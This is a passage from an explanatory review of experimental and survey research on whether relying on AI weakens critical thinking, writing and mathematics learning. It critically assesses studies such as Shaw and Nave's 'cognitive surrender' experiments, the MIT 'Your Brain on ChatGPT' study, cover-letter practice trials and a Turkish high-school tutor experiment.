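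But the experiment randomised the price of help, not how long people tried before asking for it. Persistent people may both try for longer and learn more, whatever tools they have. Learning early could also lead people to try for longer. Some objects carried markings that hinted at their position, and a participant who noticed them early would work alone for longer because she had already learned something. Wu and colleagues therefore call the link an association. Its size is also uncertain, with a 95% interval that runs from almost zero to twice the estimate. A better test would lock the help button for the first minute of each puzzle for a random half of the participants.

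The same problem affects a comparison the paper stresses. People who had asked for help later placed 3.42 objects per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. But people chose whether to ask, and those who did may have been finding the puzzles harder.

### What surveys of users can show

People often cite two surveys from 2025 as evidence that AI weakens critical thinking. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly to describe three such uses each. For each of the 936 usable examples, participants reported whether they had thought critically, and whether six kinds of mental work had taken more or less effort than without AI.

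Participants in a study by Lee and colleagues reported thinking critically in 59% of their examples of using AI. For every kind of mental work, most answers were "less effort" or "much less effort", from 55% for evaluating results to 79% for understanding and organising information. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking, while each extra point of confidence in one's own ability was associated with odds about 30% higher. Some participants wrote that they doubted their own ability, for example to compose a legal letter. The researchers report that such doubts led people to accept the AI's output by default.

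The survey is reasonable evidence of a link between low confidence and delegation, but not of lost skill. Nobody was tested, with or without AI, and each person answered only once, so there is no measure of change over time. People who reported less effort may have thought just as well with better support, and Lee and colleagues noticed that participants sometimes confused an easier task with less critical thinking about it. They say that their analysis does not establish causation.

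Some press coverage went further, such as Noor Al-Sibai's (2025) *Futurism* article, "Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills". The article quotes a sentence from the paper about workers left "atrophied and unprepared", but that sentence is from the paper's introduction and summarises Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation.

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed and interviewed 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more often had lower critical thinking scores. Cognitive offloading statistically accounted for much of the link. The survey tried to measure critical thinking itself, but it covered each person only once. People who find analysis hard may turn to AI more, which would produce the same correlation without any loss of skill. Younger participants both depended more on AI and scored lower,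 so part of the pattern may reflect age or experience. The offloading analysis does not rule out these explanations, because it assumes that AI use leads to offloading and then to weaker thinking, and data collected at a single time cannot confirm that order.

### Accepting wrong answers

Checking an answer is also a form of practice, and good experimental evidence shows that people often skip it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the extreme case cognitive surrender: adopting an AI's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, in which a person hands over a limited part of a task but still directs the reasoning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students using generative AI for mathematics, uses this contrast to explain why calculators did not cause the loss of knowledge that it reports for AI.

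Shaw and Nave used seven questions whose obvious answer is wrong. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people answered alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, always with a short explanation.

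People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions and followed 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them.

The 80% figure includes people who would have given the same wrong answer without help. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm because it compares randomly assigned groups. If the chatbot affected only the questions on which people consulted it, the 14-point fall amounts to about 27 points on those questions, which is still a large effect. The experiment also can't show how much thought people gave an answer, so someone who considered the explanation carefully and found it convincing would still count as having surrendered.

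### How people judge their own ability

The loop continues only if people come to feel less able to work alone, and there is little direct evidence that they do. Liu and colleagues found that people persisted less after losing AI help, which may be a sign that they felt less able. Other results suggest that AI makes people feel more capable. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

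In a later experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave measured confidence on each question. With the chatbot available, average confidence was 82% and accuracy was about 56%. On the one question each person answered without it, confidence was 78% and accuracy was about 53%. People overestimated themselves by about 25 points either way, so the chatbot did little to increase overconfidence in this experiment. But they were just as confident when the chatbot was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right, even though their accuracy differed by 37 points.

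High confidence could slow the loop or make it harder to notice. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), participants who overestimated their own performance relied significantly less on AI advice than the others did. If using AI gives people an inflated view of what they can do alone, they may turn to it less, and they may also fail to notice that they are getting worse. But Marta could easily become more confident in the answers she produces with AI and less confident in working without it. The experiments by Shaw and Nave mostly measured confidence in answers produced with AI, so the role of confidence is the least certain link in the loop.

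### A toy model

A small model can show what the loop would do if every link held. The numbers here are invented. Let s be Marta's skill, from 0 to 1, and p the share of her tasks that she does unaided. She learns at rate a and forgets at rate f. In each period, her skill changes by

a · p · (1 − s) − f · (1 − p) · s

The first term is what she gains from practice, which is more when she has more left to learn. The second is what she forgets because the AI did the rest of the work. Her skill settles where the two are equal:

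s = a · p / (a · p + f · (1 − p))

With a = 0.10 and f = 0.05, doing 80% of her tasks unaided keeps Marta's skill at 0.89. Doing half of them unaided keeps it at 0.67, and doing 20% keeps it at 0.33. So far in the model, if she cuts back her practice and later resumes it, her skill returns to its old level.

The loop appears when p depends on s. Suppose Marta does 80% of her tasks unaided while her skill is at least 0.6, but only 20% once it falls below that, because the work then feels too hard. Her skill can settle at either 0.89 or 0.33, and 0.6 is the tipping point between them. Say she starts at 0.89 and a busy spell forces her to delegate 80% of her work. If the spell lasts ten periods, her skill falls to 0.63, then recovers as she returns to her old habits. If it lasts twelve, her skill falls just below 0.6, so she keeps delegating after the spell ends and her skill drifts down to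 0.33.

The tipping point exists because Marta stops working unaided so abruptly as her skill falls. If the share of tasks she does unaided instead fell evenly with her skill, from 80% at full skill to 20% at none (p = 0.2 + 0.6s), her skill would settle at 0.82 wherever it started, and she would recover from any busy spell. Both versions contain the feedback loop, but only the abrupt one can trap her. Whether real people get trapped depends on how sharply they stop working alone as they get worse, which none of the experiments above measured. Even in the abrupt version, Marta could escape from a skill of 0.33 by doing 80% of her tasks unaided for seven periods, which would bring her back above 0.6.

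### The claimed threshold at 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, published a more elaborate model with a more alarming result. H is human capability, D is the share of tasks that people delegate, and K is the capability of the AI, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

The first equation closely resembles the toy model, with α for learning and β for forgetting. In the second, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (γ) and when others delegate (δ). The important difference is the factor H + ε, where ε is only 0.01. It makes learning depend on existing skill, so people who have lost nearly all their skill relearn extremely slowly even if they stop using AI, whereas in the toy model beginners learn fastest.

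Park and colleagues' prediction of near-irreversible dependence therefore follows largely from this assumption. The assumption may be right for calculus, where each step requires the one before, but it seems less suitable for simpler skills that adults regularly learn from scratch. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people who started with lower ability improved more, though probably none of them started near zero.

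The threshold comes from a simulation. In the equations, a population with full skill and no delegation is stable whenever K is below 1, but Park and colleagues simulated many individuals with random fluctuations, which can push people past the tipping point. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. Depending on the simulation's settings, the drop was steepest at a K between about 0.82 and 0.92. The same kind of simulation produced their forecasts that occasional AI failures would raise human capability 2.7-fold and that doing 20% of tasks by hand would preserve 92% more of it, so these forecasts are only as reliable as the simulation's assumptions.

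It is also unclear what a K of 0.85 means in practice. Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing an AI model's scores by those of human experts on four tests, including the American bar exam. GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 two years later. Newer models score higher still, and once K reaches 1 the equations have no stable state in which people keep their skills. But passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can do the legal tasks people would delegate to it.

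### Why a good fit to test scores is weak evidence

The model's main empirical support is its fit to mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues fitted it to 102 national results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With only three parameters, it accounted for 94.6% of the variation.

The fit used only the first equation and took delegation from outside the model, as the share of each country's population that was online. It did not include K or the second equation, in which falling skill leads to more delegation, so it cannot support either the feedback loop or the threshold.

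Internet access is also a poor measure of how much thinking pupils delegate, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, after the last of these tests. Many other things changed in the same two decades, including school curricula, immigration and smartphone use, and the pandemic closed schools shortly before the 2022 round. Any of these could have lowered scores as internet use rose.

A high percentage of explained variation is also easier to reach than it looks, because PISA scores differ far more between countries than within a country over time. A model that puts each country near its usual level will fit well even if it is wrong about why scores changed. Separate straight lines for each country explained even more of the variation, 98.1%. Park and colleagues prefer their model because it needs far fewer parameters. That is a good reason to prefer it as a summary of the data, but it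 isn't evidence that forgetting through disuse produced the scores.

They also estimated forgetting rates for education, medicine, navigation and aviation, choosing β in each case to match one reported decline. They acknowledge that this leaves no data to test the model. For aviation, they treated the finding that 38% of pilots failed certain tasks as a 38% loss of capability, although a pilot can fail a test after losing only a little skill.

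In a second model, presented in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) split human ability into reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge, and let AI strengthen or weaken each one and the links between them. Depending on the settings, AI can raise abilities, lower them gradually, or set off cycles in which they rise and fall. If reasoning contributes too little to building knowledge, there is no longer a level at which both abilities could hold steady. Jolakoski and colleagues call irreversible decline a modelling hypothesis and an open empirical question. The 0.85 threshold should be treated the same way, because two reasonable sets of assumptions lead to such different futures.

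### Do users learn to correct their reliance?

People who were misled by a wrong answer might check the next one, and with enough experience they might learn when to trust the tool. This would break the loop without outside help. Earlier research on "algorithm aversion", cited by Shaw and Nave, offers some evidence for this. It found that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake.

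Their own experiment with 450 people tested this more directly. About half of the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed its correct answers slightly more often. So people can become more selective about which answers they follow within seven questions.

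Even with payment and feedback, participants accepted 58% of the chatbot's wrong answers. They got 46% of questions right when the chatbot was set to be wrong, against 64% when they worked without it. The control group got 31% and 42%. Payment and feedback raised scores both with and without the chatbot, but a misleading chatbot still lowered them by at least as much as it did in the control group.

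Outside an experiment, feedback is slower and rarer. Suppose Marta's assistant makes a mistake in one task in 50, and she checks one task in ten. She will find about one mistake in every 500 tasks. If finding so few reassures her and she checks half as often, she will find about one in every 1,000. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a paper on students, hypothesizes that repeated delegation becomes a habit in this way, and that trust speeds up the process. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how people who supervise AI agents similarly stop paying close attention because they must approve so many steps.

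Learning when to trust the AI would also not be enough to protect a skill. If an assistant is right 99% of the time, a user who rarely checks it is judging its accuracy well but still gets little practice. To correct for that, she would need to know how well she works alone, and her assisted results are a misleading guide. Wu and colleagues used performance in the middle of their experiment to predict performance on the final test, and the predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for those who had not.

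Some users try to maintain their skills. Thirteen of the 319 workers in the survey by Lee and colleagues mentioned learning as a reason to think critically about AI output. One of them studied every correction ChatGPT made to an important email, and said that later emails needed fewer. Using AI made this person more skilled and less dependent on help. A sales representative in the same survey had less choice. They had to meet a daily quota or risk being fired, and used AI because there was no time to think much about the results. Someone in that position may know how far to trust the tool and what they lose by relying on it, but still have to use it.

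## Does writing with AI make people worse writers?

The best-known experiment on this question comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people from universities around Boston, most of them students, to write short essays while wearing an electrode headset. Eighteen could use only ChatGPT, 18 could search the web but not use AI, and 18 had no tools. Everyone wrote three essays in separate sessions, with 20 minutes for each. The questions came from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and included whether art can change people's lives and whether a perfect society is possible.

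An MIT study by Kosmyna and colleagues concluded that relying on ChatGPT probably weakens learning. Much larger experiments have found that after practising with AI, people write better on their own. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because very little of the MIT study tested how well people could write.

### Brain activity, memory and ownership

Kosmyna and colleagues used electrodes at 32 points on the scalp to estimate connectivity, or how well the electrical signal at one point helps predict the signal at another. Connectivity was generally strongest in people who wrote without tools, weaker in those who searched the web, and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. In some of the slower brain rhythms, it was up to 55% lower in the ChatGPT group than in the group without tools. The researchers take this as a sign that ChatGPT users did less of the planning and composing themselves.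 That is plausible, since by the third session the ChatGPT group was mostly copying and pasting.

After each session, participants tried to quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, and said how much of the essay was their own.

| Out of 18 people in each group | ChatGPT | Web search | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted correctly, session 1 | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| Quoted correctly, session 2 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
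| Quoted correctly, session 3 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 1 | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 2 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 3 | 12 | 17 | 18 |

The zero in the first row comes from session 1, when participants didn't know they would be asked to quote a sentence. From session 2 on they knew, and most of the ChatGPT group could do it. So people who write with ChatGPT may not remember their sentences by default, but they can when they have a reason to.

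In session 1, fewer web searchers than ChatGPT users said their essay was fully their own, although three ChatGPT users and no web searchers said that none of it was theirs. These figures only partly support the usual summary that ChatGPT users felt the least ownership.

### The fourth session and "cognitive debt"

The first three sessions can't show whether using ChatGPT affected how people wrote without it, because the ChatGPT group always had it. To test this, Kosmyna and colleagues held an optional fourth session in which people switched tools. Of the 18 people who returned, nine former ChatGPT users wrote without tools, and nine people from the group without tools used ChatGPT. Everyone chose a topic they had already written about.

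When the former ChatGPT users wrote their first unaided essay in the study, they showed more connectivity than the group without tools had shown in its first session, though they had the advantage of a familiar topic. They showed less than that group had reached by its second and third sessions. Kosmyna and colleagues see this gap as a lasting effect of relying on AI, but by those sessions the group without tools had already practiced writing unaided in the study.

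The former ChatGPT users also kept returning to a narrow set of ideas and to phrases from their earlier essays. Kosmyna and colleagues attribute this to "cognitive debt", in which repeated reliance on AI replaces the effort of independent thinking. In their account, this saves the user effort at first but later leads to weaker critical thinking, less creativity and greater vulnerability to manipulation. They rightly call this finding preliminary, since it rests on nine people and nobody tested them for vulnerability to manipulation.

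The paper also contradicts itself on how well people could quote their fourth essay. According to the results section, seven of the nine people who had just written without tools quoted correctly, compared with one of the nine who had just used ChatGPT. The discussion section reverses these numbers, so that only one of the former ChatGPT users could quote an essay written without help. If the results section is right, people quote badly when ChatGPT has helped with that essay and recover as soon as they write alone, so there is no debt. If the discussion section is right, earlier use of ChatGPT weakened people's memory even for sentences they wrote themselves. The results section's version fits the pattern in session 1 better, but the abstract follows the discussion section's.

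Only three of the nine former ChatGPT users recognised all three topics they had written about, while all nine people from the group without tools did, which is a clearer sign of weak memory. People seem to retain less from essays that ChatGPT helped them write. That matters for a student who writes to learn the material, but it doesn't make her a worse writer. The study has little evidence on writing itself, but what it has is favourable. Two English teachers who didn't know that the groups existed gave high marks to the essays that the former ChatGPT users wrote unaided.

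### Criticisms of the MIT study

In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) welcome the research but think its conclusions go too far. They calculate that a study of this design needs about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Even for the more usual 80% chance, the same method gives roughly 100 participants, nearly twice as many as took part. Some of the comparisons between topics had only two to four essays per group.

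Stanković and colleagues have more specific doubts about the brain recordings. With 32 electrodes there are about 1,000 pairs to compare, and at the usual 5% threshold about 50 of them would appear to differ by chance. Kosmyna and colleagues say they corrected for multiple comparisons, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell from the paper how consistently they did so. The paper also calls a connection "significant" when it was stronger in one group than in another, so the number of significant connections does not measure total brain activity. In the beta frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more such connections than the group without tools.

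The idea of cognitive debt also doesn't easily explain why the web searchers, who relied on an outside tool too, could quote their essays about as well as people who had none. Stanković and colleagues also question whether reciting a sentence is a good measure of learning. The interviewers asked participants to summarise their main arguments, which would reveal more about understanding, but the original paper doesn't report the results. Overall, Stanković and colleagues find no strong evidence that using ChatGPT harmed performance.

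Kosmyna and colleagues had already conceded some of this. In *Time*, Chow reported that Kosmyna thought it important to release the findings even though no journal had reviewed them yet. On the project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the team asks readers to treat all the conclusions with caution and lists limitations, including the small local sample and the use of a single AI product. The team also words its summary more mildly there, calling for research into "any potential changes" rather than warning of "a likely decrease in learning skills", as it does in the paper. But the website still says that the ChatGPT group did worse "at all levels: neural, linguistic, scoring", which is hard to reconcile with the teachers' marks for the fourth session.

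The study provides no estimate of whether ChatGPT made participants better or worse writers, so the criticisms don't show that it did no harm. Estimating the effect would require comparing the former ChatGPT users' unaided essays with a fourth unaided essay from people who hadn't used ChatGPT in the study. Nobody wrote one, because everyone who returned from the group without tools switched to ChatGPT for their fourth essay.

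### Practising with an AI editor

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025; revised February 2026) tested writing skill directly. In the first of its three experiments, 2,238 people recruited online improved a badly written cover letter for a job application, then had a short lesson on five principles of practical writing: use fewer words, make the text easy to read, make it easy to navigate, format it sparingly, and make it easy to respond to. One group then rewrote a second letter with an AI tool that instantly revised text according to the same principles, another rewrote it alone, and a third skipped the practice. Finally, everyone had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI.

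The people who practised with AI typed about a quarter as much as those who practised alone, finished slightly sooner, and said they had made less effort. Yet practising with AI had a positive skilling effect. The AI group's unaided letters were better by 0.38 standard deviations, which means that the average person in that group wrote a better letter than about 65% of those who had practised alone. In a similar test the next day, which 87% of the participants took, the gap was 0.41 standard deviations.

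Most people didn't expect this result. When Lira and colleagues described the experiment to 150 other people, 65% predicted that practising alone would teach more than practising with AI. In their survey of 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28, 79% agreed that AI makes people lazier and 62% that it makes them learn less. The experiment fits the belief about laziness quite well, but not the belief about learning.

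The comparison makes the AI tool look a little better than it should, because people who had practised alone wrote no better a day later than people who had not practised at all. Someone who rewrites one letter in four minutes, without an example to follow, has little chance to find out what they are doing wrong.

In their second experiment, with 2,997 people, Lira and colleagues compared AI with other kinds of help. Everyone rewrote a letter alone and came back the next day to improve it. One group had the AI tool, another had comments and a rewritten version from a professional editor, and a third could search Google for examples and tips. The 49 editors had 25 years of experience on average. In the final unaided test, the AI group beat the Google group by 0.46 standard deviations and the group with editors' help by 0.20.

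GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, assigned these scores based on how well each letter followed the five principles. The main problem is probably that the lesson, the tool and the marking all used the same principles. An editor with 25 years' experience may have had other priorities, and a participant who learned those from the editor would have gained little credit. An AI marker might also favour AI-like writing, but this is probably a smaller problem, because two human raters agreed with GPT-4o about as closely as they agreed with each other, and scores from a rival model, Claude, gave similar results.

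A second measure supports this suspicion. Lira and colleagues showed other people pairs of letters and asked which applicant they would rather interview. They chose applicants who had practised with AI 51% of the time, the same rate as for applicants whom an editor had helped. They chose applicants in the Google group 47% of the time. By this measure, AI practice was only as good as an editor's help, which is still impressive for a tool that costs almost nothing to use. AI practice beat editors only in the scores for following the principles, and those scores were only modestly correlated with the choice of applicant (around 0.3).

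Most of the gains seem to have come from seeing a good example. In the third experiment, with 2,003 people, some participants did not practise and only looked at a letter the AI had revised. They spent about three minutes less on this step than people who practised alone, yet their later unaided letters were 0.37 standard deviations better. They did as well as people who had used the AI tool themselves, immediately and a day later.

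Lira and colleagues infer that learning depends on both how much effort people put in and how much they learn from each bit of effort. AI can reduce people's effort while increasing how much they learn from it. In the dependence loop, less practice leads to less skill. That did not happen here, because people had learned so little from practising without the tool.

In the first and third experiments, the people who practised "without AI" saw a short AI-written comment before the test, suggesting one improvement to their letter. These two experiments therefore compare seeing a whole AI revision with seeing one AI suggestion, and neither includes a group that practised with no AI feedback.

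It is uncertain how far the result extends beyond cover letters. Each participant edited a short text that someone else had written, and much of what the tool did, such as cutting long sentences and turning paragraphs into bulleted lists, was easy to see and could be learned from one example. When Marta writes a report on an insurance claim, she has to decide what the file means before she can think about formatting. Still, the task resembles a common use of AI. Lira and colleagues cite a large sample of ChatGPT conversations in which about two thirds of the writing requests were for changes to existing text. But unlike the participants, those users had not just had a lesson on what to look for, and most of them probably weren't expecting a test.

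### Learning a subject while writing about it

Students more often write to learn a subject than to learn how to write. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested this kind of writing with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. Each student had 35 minutes to learn about gene editing, carbon capture or blockchain and write an essay of about 500 words. Students in half the computer rooms were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of them did. Everyone then took a test without aids. About a week later, nearly all returned to take a second test and write another essay on the same subject, again without aids.

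In October 2026, Contractor and Reyes reported that students with access to AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the other group on the immediate test (63% versus 56%). A week later, they were ahead by 0.21 standard deviations, and graders who didn't know which students had had access rated their unaided essays 0.24 standard deviations higher. The evidence for the later gains is weak, because neither is significant at the usual 5% level.

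The immediate gain may be smaller than it looks. Students in the AI rooms broke the rules of the first test more often, and leaving out those who admitted it reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15. No student broke the rules in the second session, so this doesn't affect the later results.

These students spent just as long on the task as the others, but the share of time they spent writing was about 5 percentage points smaller, and they spent more time reading and searching. That would explain why they knew more, and their second essays may also have been better because of this knowledge. A week later, the clearest gain was in the use of evidence and examples, which depends on remembering them. Ratings of style and clarity also improved, which is a better sign of writing skill, while organisation improved the least. An essay on an unfamiliar subject would have been a better test of writing skill.

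The average also combines students who used AI in different ways. Delegating use means having the AI produce the answer, and explanatory use means asking it for explanations or hints. A research assistant read the students' conversations and classified 61% of the AI users as working with the AI, mainly by asking for explanations, 9% as having it do the work, and 27% as doing both. The table gives each group's lead over the students without AI, in standard deviations.

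| Use of AI | First test | Test a week later | Essay with AI | Unaided essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Both | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Delegating | 0.29 | −0.24 | 1.50 | −0.14 |

The students who delegated submitted by far the best essays but showed no benefit a week later. We would expect this if they had learned little while the AI wrote. But they were only about seven people, 9% of the AI users, and they chose to delegate. They also spent less time on the assignment, so they may have cared less about it.

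The classification is unstable. In their July 2026 version, Contractor and Reyes counted 32% of AI users as delegating, more than three times the share in the October version. The overall gain on essays that students wrote with AI also changed, from small and uncertain in July to a clear 0.34 standard deviations in October. The gains on the tests changed less, so they deserve more confidence than anything in the table about delegation.

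### Senior and junior patent lawyers

Professionals can't always learn from a good draft. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant and later worked without it. Senior lawyers' unassisted work improved, but junior lawyers' did not.

Experience may explain the difference. The wording of a patent determines what a competitor may copy, so replacing "a metal hinge" with "a hinge" can change the patent's value. A senior lawyer who sees the AI make that change can tell whether it was clever or reckless, and may remember the change. A junior lawyer may think both versions are equally good.

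If so, we might expect AI to help only people who already write well, but other results count against this. Lira and colleagues found that the benefit of AI practice did not depend on how well people wrote at the start. Contractor and Reyes cite Cruces and colleagues (2026), who found that adults with less education kept some of their gains after losing AI help. However, participants in the cover-letter experiments had just been taught what to look for, which gave them an advantage over a junior patent lawyer. Perhaps people need to know what makes a text good before they can learn from an example, and for cover letters a few minutes of teaching is enough.

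### Ownership and confidence

A person can write as well as before and still have lost something she cares about. Some MIT participants said using ChatGPT felt like cheating or made them feel guilty. One had gone back to it for lack of time.

Kosmyna and colleagues treat people's low sense of ownership over their essays as a sign that they felt less in control of their own thinking. Stanković and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that someone who pasted in half an essay and says half of it is hers is answering accurately. Whether feeling little ownership is a loss depends on the text. Few people need to feel like the author of a parking complaint, but a student who wanted to work out what she thinks about loyalty may be disappointed with an essay that isn't hers. In the fourth session, all the participants preferred their new essay to the previous one. One former ChatGPT user thought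 the AI version was more complete but liked the detail in her own.

The experiments show little sign that writing with AI damages confidence. In the cover-letter experiments, people who had practised with AI rated their own writing about as highly as those who had practised alone. They did not credit themselves with the AI's skill, and if anything they overlooked their own improvement. The Middlebury students with AI felt no more or less effective than the others, and enjoyed the task slightly more.

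Experience with AI may even make people's expectations of it more realistic. At the end of the Middlebury study, students who had not had AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by about 26 percentage points. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3 points, close to the actual gain of 4. But these guesses were about one test, and a person who judges that correctly can still feel unable to start a difficult letter alone.

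These are all effects of a few sessions at most, and years of use might affect confidence differently.

### Do texts grow more alike?

If many people take suggestions from the same few models, their texts may become more similar even when each text improves. Tests of individual skill would not detect this. A better cover letter helps an applicant, but if 100 applicants improve their letters in the same way, an employer learns less from reading them.

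Kosmyna and colleagues found that essays from the ChatGPT group resembled one another in their names, phrases and connections between ideas. The English teachers noticed repeated phrasing and called some of the essays "soulless", though they gave those essays high marks for language and structure. But the pattern depended on the measure and the topic. On the questions about loyalty and happiness, the web searchers' essays stood out most, and the other two groups' essays differed little from each other. The researchers also had another AI model write essays on the same questions. On average, essays by people without tools were about as similar to that model's essays as the ChatGPT group's were.

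At Middlebury, essays students wrote with AI were no more alike than essays written without it, even though AI had written a good deal of the text. Contractor and Reyes measured similarity with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The average similarity between essays on the same question was 0.79 without AI and practically the same with it, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

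Contractor and Reyes contrast this with earlier studies. Doshi and Hauser (2024) and Meincke and colleagues (2025) found that people's ideas varied less when AI helped with creative writing or brainstorming, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer-support agents' messages became more alike. Contractor and Reyes suggest that support questions have standard answers and that brainstormers pick up the same AI suggestions, whereas an essay question allows many good responses. That may be part of the explanation, but all their students read the same introductory text on a technical subject, so the essays were bound to be similar in content with or without AI. Embeddings also mostly capture content, so they could miss the similar tone that the English teachers heard.

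The two studies also found different results after people stopped using AI. Some of the former ChatGPT users at MIT went on using phrases from their AI-assisted essays. At Middlebury, an AI-text detector attributed 22 percentage points more of the text to AI when students could use it in the first session, but the difference was under one point in the unaided essays they wrote a week later. One session may be too little to change how somebody writes. The MIT participants had three sessions, but only nine returned, which is too few to establish that three sessions are enough.

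### How these results fit together

The results of the three experiments conflict less than the headlines about them do. Someone who writes with AI can remember fewer of her sentences while also knowing more about the subject and following the rules of clear writing better, and each experiment mainly measured one of these effects. Which effect matters depends on why a person is writing. A student preparing for an oral exam needs to remember her argument, but a job applicant can forget her cover letter once she has sent it.

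The tasks also differ in how much people can learn from a finished text. Anyone who compares a rambling letter with a concise revision can see what changed and try the same thing next time. But most of the work in an essay on whether a perfect society is possible is choosing a position and discarding bad arguments, and little of that is visible in the finished text. Lira and colleagues make a similar point about mathematics and programming, where a correct answer often doesn't reveal how to reach it. If this is right, AI examples should help most with the parts of writing that are visible on the page, such as length, order and tone, and least with working out what to say.

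What people did with the effort they saved probably also matters. The Middlebury students had the web, an introductory text and a test to prepare for, and many spent the time reading. The MIT participants in the ChatGPT group could consult nothing else and had 20 minutes, so they could do little with the AI's text except edit it or paste it in. The rules of each study therefore partly determined how people used the tool. A student who pastes in an essay the night before a deadline is closer to the MIT experiment, while asking for an explanation and then writing is more like what happened at Middlebury.

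The largest gap in the evidence is on long-term effects. The cover-letter experiments involved a single use of AI, and even the MIT study had only three sessions with it before the switch. Examples may teach a lot at first and less later, while the effects of writing less add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good AI revisions raise Marta's score on an unaided writing test by 6 points in the first week and teach her nothing after that, while each week of writing less lowers it by a quarter of a point. She would be ahead for the first 24 weeks, but 7 points behind after a year. A test the next day would show a clear benefit and miss the later loss. If she kept learning from the revisions, as the worker who studied ChatGPT's corrections to an important email seems to have done, she might never fall behind.

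## Do people learn less when AI helps them with mathematics, reading or programming?

If people learn from AI mainly by studying good examples, they should learn less from it in mathematics and programming than they did from revised cover letters, because a correct answer or a working script shows little of how to reach it. Several experiments suggest that people do learn less when the AI gives them complete answers, but others found no loss, and a few found a gain. Most of these experiments tested people on new material, so a low score after using AI usually means that they learned less, and isn't evidence that they lost an existing skill.

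### School mathematics with a chatbot or a tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment carried out in autumn 2023 during the mathematics lessons of nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. Each of about fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already studied, and the students then worked through practice problems and took an exam without notes or devices. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and the practice and exam scores both counted towards the students' grades.

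During practice, some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which answered questions much as ChatGPT does. The remaining classes had a tutor built on the same model. Its hidden instructions contained the correct solutions, the mistakes that teachers expected, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer. The school places most students in classes at random, so the groups were comparable.

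| Average score out of 100 | Textbook and notes | Chatbot | Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with any AI available | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| Exam, without AI | 32 | 27 | 32 |

During practice, students with the chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only a textbook, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group, while the chatbot group scored 17% lower. Average scores were low, so this gap was about 5 points out of 100 (0.2 standard deviations).

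Bastani and colleagues gave the chatbot each of the 57 practice problems ten times, using the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. The students might therefore have done badly because the chatbot misled them, or because they copied answers without working anything out. To separate these explanations, the researchers checked whether students lost more marks on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot tended to get wrong. Errors in its reasoning made no significant difference, and Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch".

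That explanation is more likely, but the analysis does not prove it. For practice problems that the chatbot always solved correctly, the estimated loss on the exam was about 3.5 points, but the margin of error includes zero. Current models would get nearly all of these problems right, which would remove any harm from wrong answers but make copying more tempting.

The tutor prevented the loss on the exam but produced no gain, even though students with the tutor more than doubled their practice scores. Unlike the chatbot, the tutor had the solutions and withheld them from students, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences protected them. Students with the tutor mistakenly thought it had improved their exam results, and students with the chatbot did not notice that they had done worse.

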